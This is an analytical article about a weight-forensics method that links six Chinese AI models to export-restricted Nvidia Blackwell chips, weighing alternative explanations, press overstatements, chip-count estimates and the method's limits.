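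The researchers also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was right every time. That record alone can't rule out an error rate of up to about 12%, and it is more relevant to the Blackwell results if many of the 24 models were originally trained on Blackwell chips. Developers disclose little about their hardware, which limits such checks. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on its site in May 2026 and found few details of the hardware used to train them.

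Earlier models from the same four companies match Hopper, as do the newest models DePue examined from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun. These results are reassuring because they show that the method doesn't match every model to Blackwell.

### The six models

| Model | Developer | Matching Nvidia chips | Tested on a physical Blackwell chip | AMD chip ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek | B200 or B300 | Yes | Yes |
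| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | GB200 or GB300 | No | No |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3.1-Pro | Moonshot AI | GB200 or GB300 | No | No |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | B200 or B300 | No | No |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group | GB200 or GB300 | No | No |

Only five of the six models were trained from scratch. Moonshot made K3.1-Pro by training K3 further, so it inherited K3's pattern. A copy of K3 retrained by someone else could inherit the pattern too, so an investigator has to find out which model an upload was trained from before drawing conclusions about the account that uploaded it.

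One model can also contain more than one pattern. Most of the weights in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code match Hopper, but a small part matches the B200 or B300. Moonshot presumably added that part later.

The main alternative explanation is the MI300X, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. It normally has 304 processing units, but its owner can configure it to make fewer available to software. DePue tested a real MI300X with 148 and then 152 units active and got the same layouts as on Blackwell.

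DePue ruled out AMD for V4-Flash because AMD and Nvidia chips sometimes calculate slightly different values from the same random numbers. He found 377 surviving weights for which the two makers' results differed, of which 363 matched Nvidia and none matched AMD. He could not make this distinction for the other five models, but considers AMD very unlikely because somebody would have had to set up all the chips that created the starting values in the same unusual way.

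That argument is stronger for MiniMax-M3 than for the other four. Half of 304 is 152, so dividing an MI300X into two equal parts would produce the GB200 layout without anyone choosing an unusual number. No such simple division produces 148. But even if AMD chips explained the layout, the question about export controls would remain. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* points out that the United States also restricts exports of these AMD chips to China.

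### From starting values to an export violation

The pattern identifies the chip that wrote the model's starting values. Writing them is a tiny part of making a model, and a company could do it on one machine and then train the model for months on others. The report, which DePue's group revised on the day it appeared, says the pattern "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". That wording is reasonable, because a developer would usually create the starting values on the machines it was about to train on, and it is hard to see why a company with no other use for Blackwell chips would get one just for this step.

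Some accounts claim more than the evidence supports. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, opens by claiming that restricted chips trained the models, although he later adds that the models may not have been trained entirely on Nvidia hardware. Claburn quotes the report's statement that the four companies are using Blackwell "to create their AI models", but "create" could cover either step.

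Even if Blackwell chips did all the training, the weights don't show where the chips were, who owned them or how the developer got access to them. A smuggled server in China and a rented one in Thailand would leave the same pattern, and US rules generally allowed the rental when these companies made their models. The report therefore doesn't claim that anyone broke export controls, though it says nobody has reported a US licence for sending these chips to the four companies.

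US officials have made more specific allegations. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (February 2026) reports a senior official's claim that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips, which the official thought were probably at the company's data centre in Inner Mongolia. In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had also used GB300s in Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* also reports the US government's claim that Moonshot bought Blackwell systems and rented time abroad.

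The officials did not publish technical evidence, so DePue's analysis is useful support for part of what they said. Kimi K3 matches the group that includes the GB300, which is what we would expect if Kratsios is right. But the match fits the purchase and the rental equally well, and only the purchase would put restricted chips in Moonshot's possession. Investigators would need contracts, shipping records or a signed reply from the chips to tell the two apart.

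A Blackwell pattern may become more informative in models that companies start after the November 2026 rule on large rentals takes full effect, because fewer of the innocent explanations will then be possible without a licence. A small rental would still be possible without one, and it is enough to write a model's starting values.

### How many chips the training needed

The pattern is the same whether a company used one Blackwell chip or ten thousand, so it contains no information about the number. DePue estimated that separately from the size of each model and the amount of text it learned from:

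number of chips = calculations needed for training ÷ (rated speed of one chip × share of that speed achieved × training time)

For V4-Flash, he assumed that the chips ran at 35% of their rated speed for six to eight weeks, which gives 1,000 to 1,500 chips. If they ran for half as long, the company would have needed twice as many. Allowing for such uncertainties, his range for this model is 250 to 4,500 chips. The whole range depends on the assumption that the same type of chip generated the starting values and did the training.

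Many press reports give much larger numbers, mostly because they describe other models or add several together. Fakti.bg's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets* reports estimates of about 4,500 chips for Kimi K3, 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 12,000 for all five training runs. At roughly $70,000 per chip, a price the report took from a newspaper's account of a data centre in Malaysia, each of the two largest groups of chips would have cost $200 million to $300 million to buy. Renting them would have cost much less.

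The researchers say they are not confident in any of these numbers, according to The Vanguard, so Tom's Hardware overstates the result when it says they "figured out" an approximate count. If the range for V4-Flash is typical, the true numbers could be several times higher or lower.

### Who has checked the analysis

DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have independently checked his results, but he hasn't named them. Both companies compete with the four Chinese developers. Without names or a written account, nobody else can judge what the researchers checked.

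Soha cites a 14 November analysis that found the published code came with data for only five sets of weights. These did not include DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, so outsiders could use the code and data to check at most four of the six models. DePue offers reviewers his scripts, the selected rows and the test results on request. As of mid-November, no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

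This shouldn't be hard to fix. The weights are public, so DePue can't have altered them to suit his conclusion, and a sceptic could check the result with only the seed, a copy of PyTorch and a few hours on a rented B300. An exact match for 445 rows would be very hard to explain any other way. The other four starts deserve more attention, especially the three that nobody has tested on a Blackwell chip.

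The Vanguard found no comment from the companies named in the report. They could help settle the matter by publishing their training records or naming the data centres they used. Nvidia had previously called reports of smuggling "far-fetched", according to Financial Express, but it was not responding to this analysis.

### When the method finds nothing

The method needs published weights, so it can't be used on a model that its developer offers only through a website. It also needs starting values that a GPU generated in a recognisable pattern. An ordinary processor doesn't divide the work among streaming multiprocessors, so a model whose starting values were generated on one lacks this pattern, whatever chips trained it afterwards. A model whose developer used different software may lack it too. Meituan, another Chinese company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised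 chips that are not GPUs. If those chips also generated the starting values, the model would have no Nvidia pattern.

Training can also overwrite the surviving values. Quantisation would usually rule out a bit-for-bit comparison, though a weaker statistical match might still be possible. An investigator who has only a redistributor's quantised copy should therefore look for the original release first.

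DePue found no pattern in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a later model than the one that gave his clearest result. In February the US official had predicted that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of American chips from its work. The missing pattern fits that prediction, but it could also mean that DeepSeek had simply changed its software or started the model on an ordinary processor. Now that the method is public, developers can easily avoid leaving a pattern. Future models without one will provide very little evidence about the chips their developers used, and the method may be most useful for models that companies published before they knew about it.
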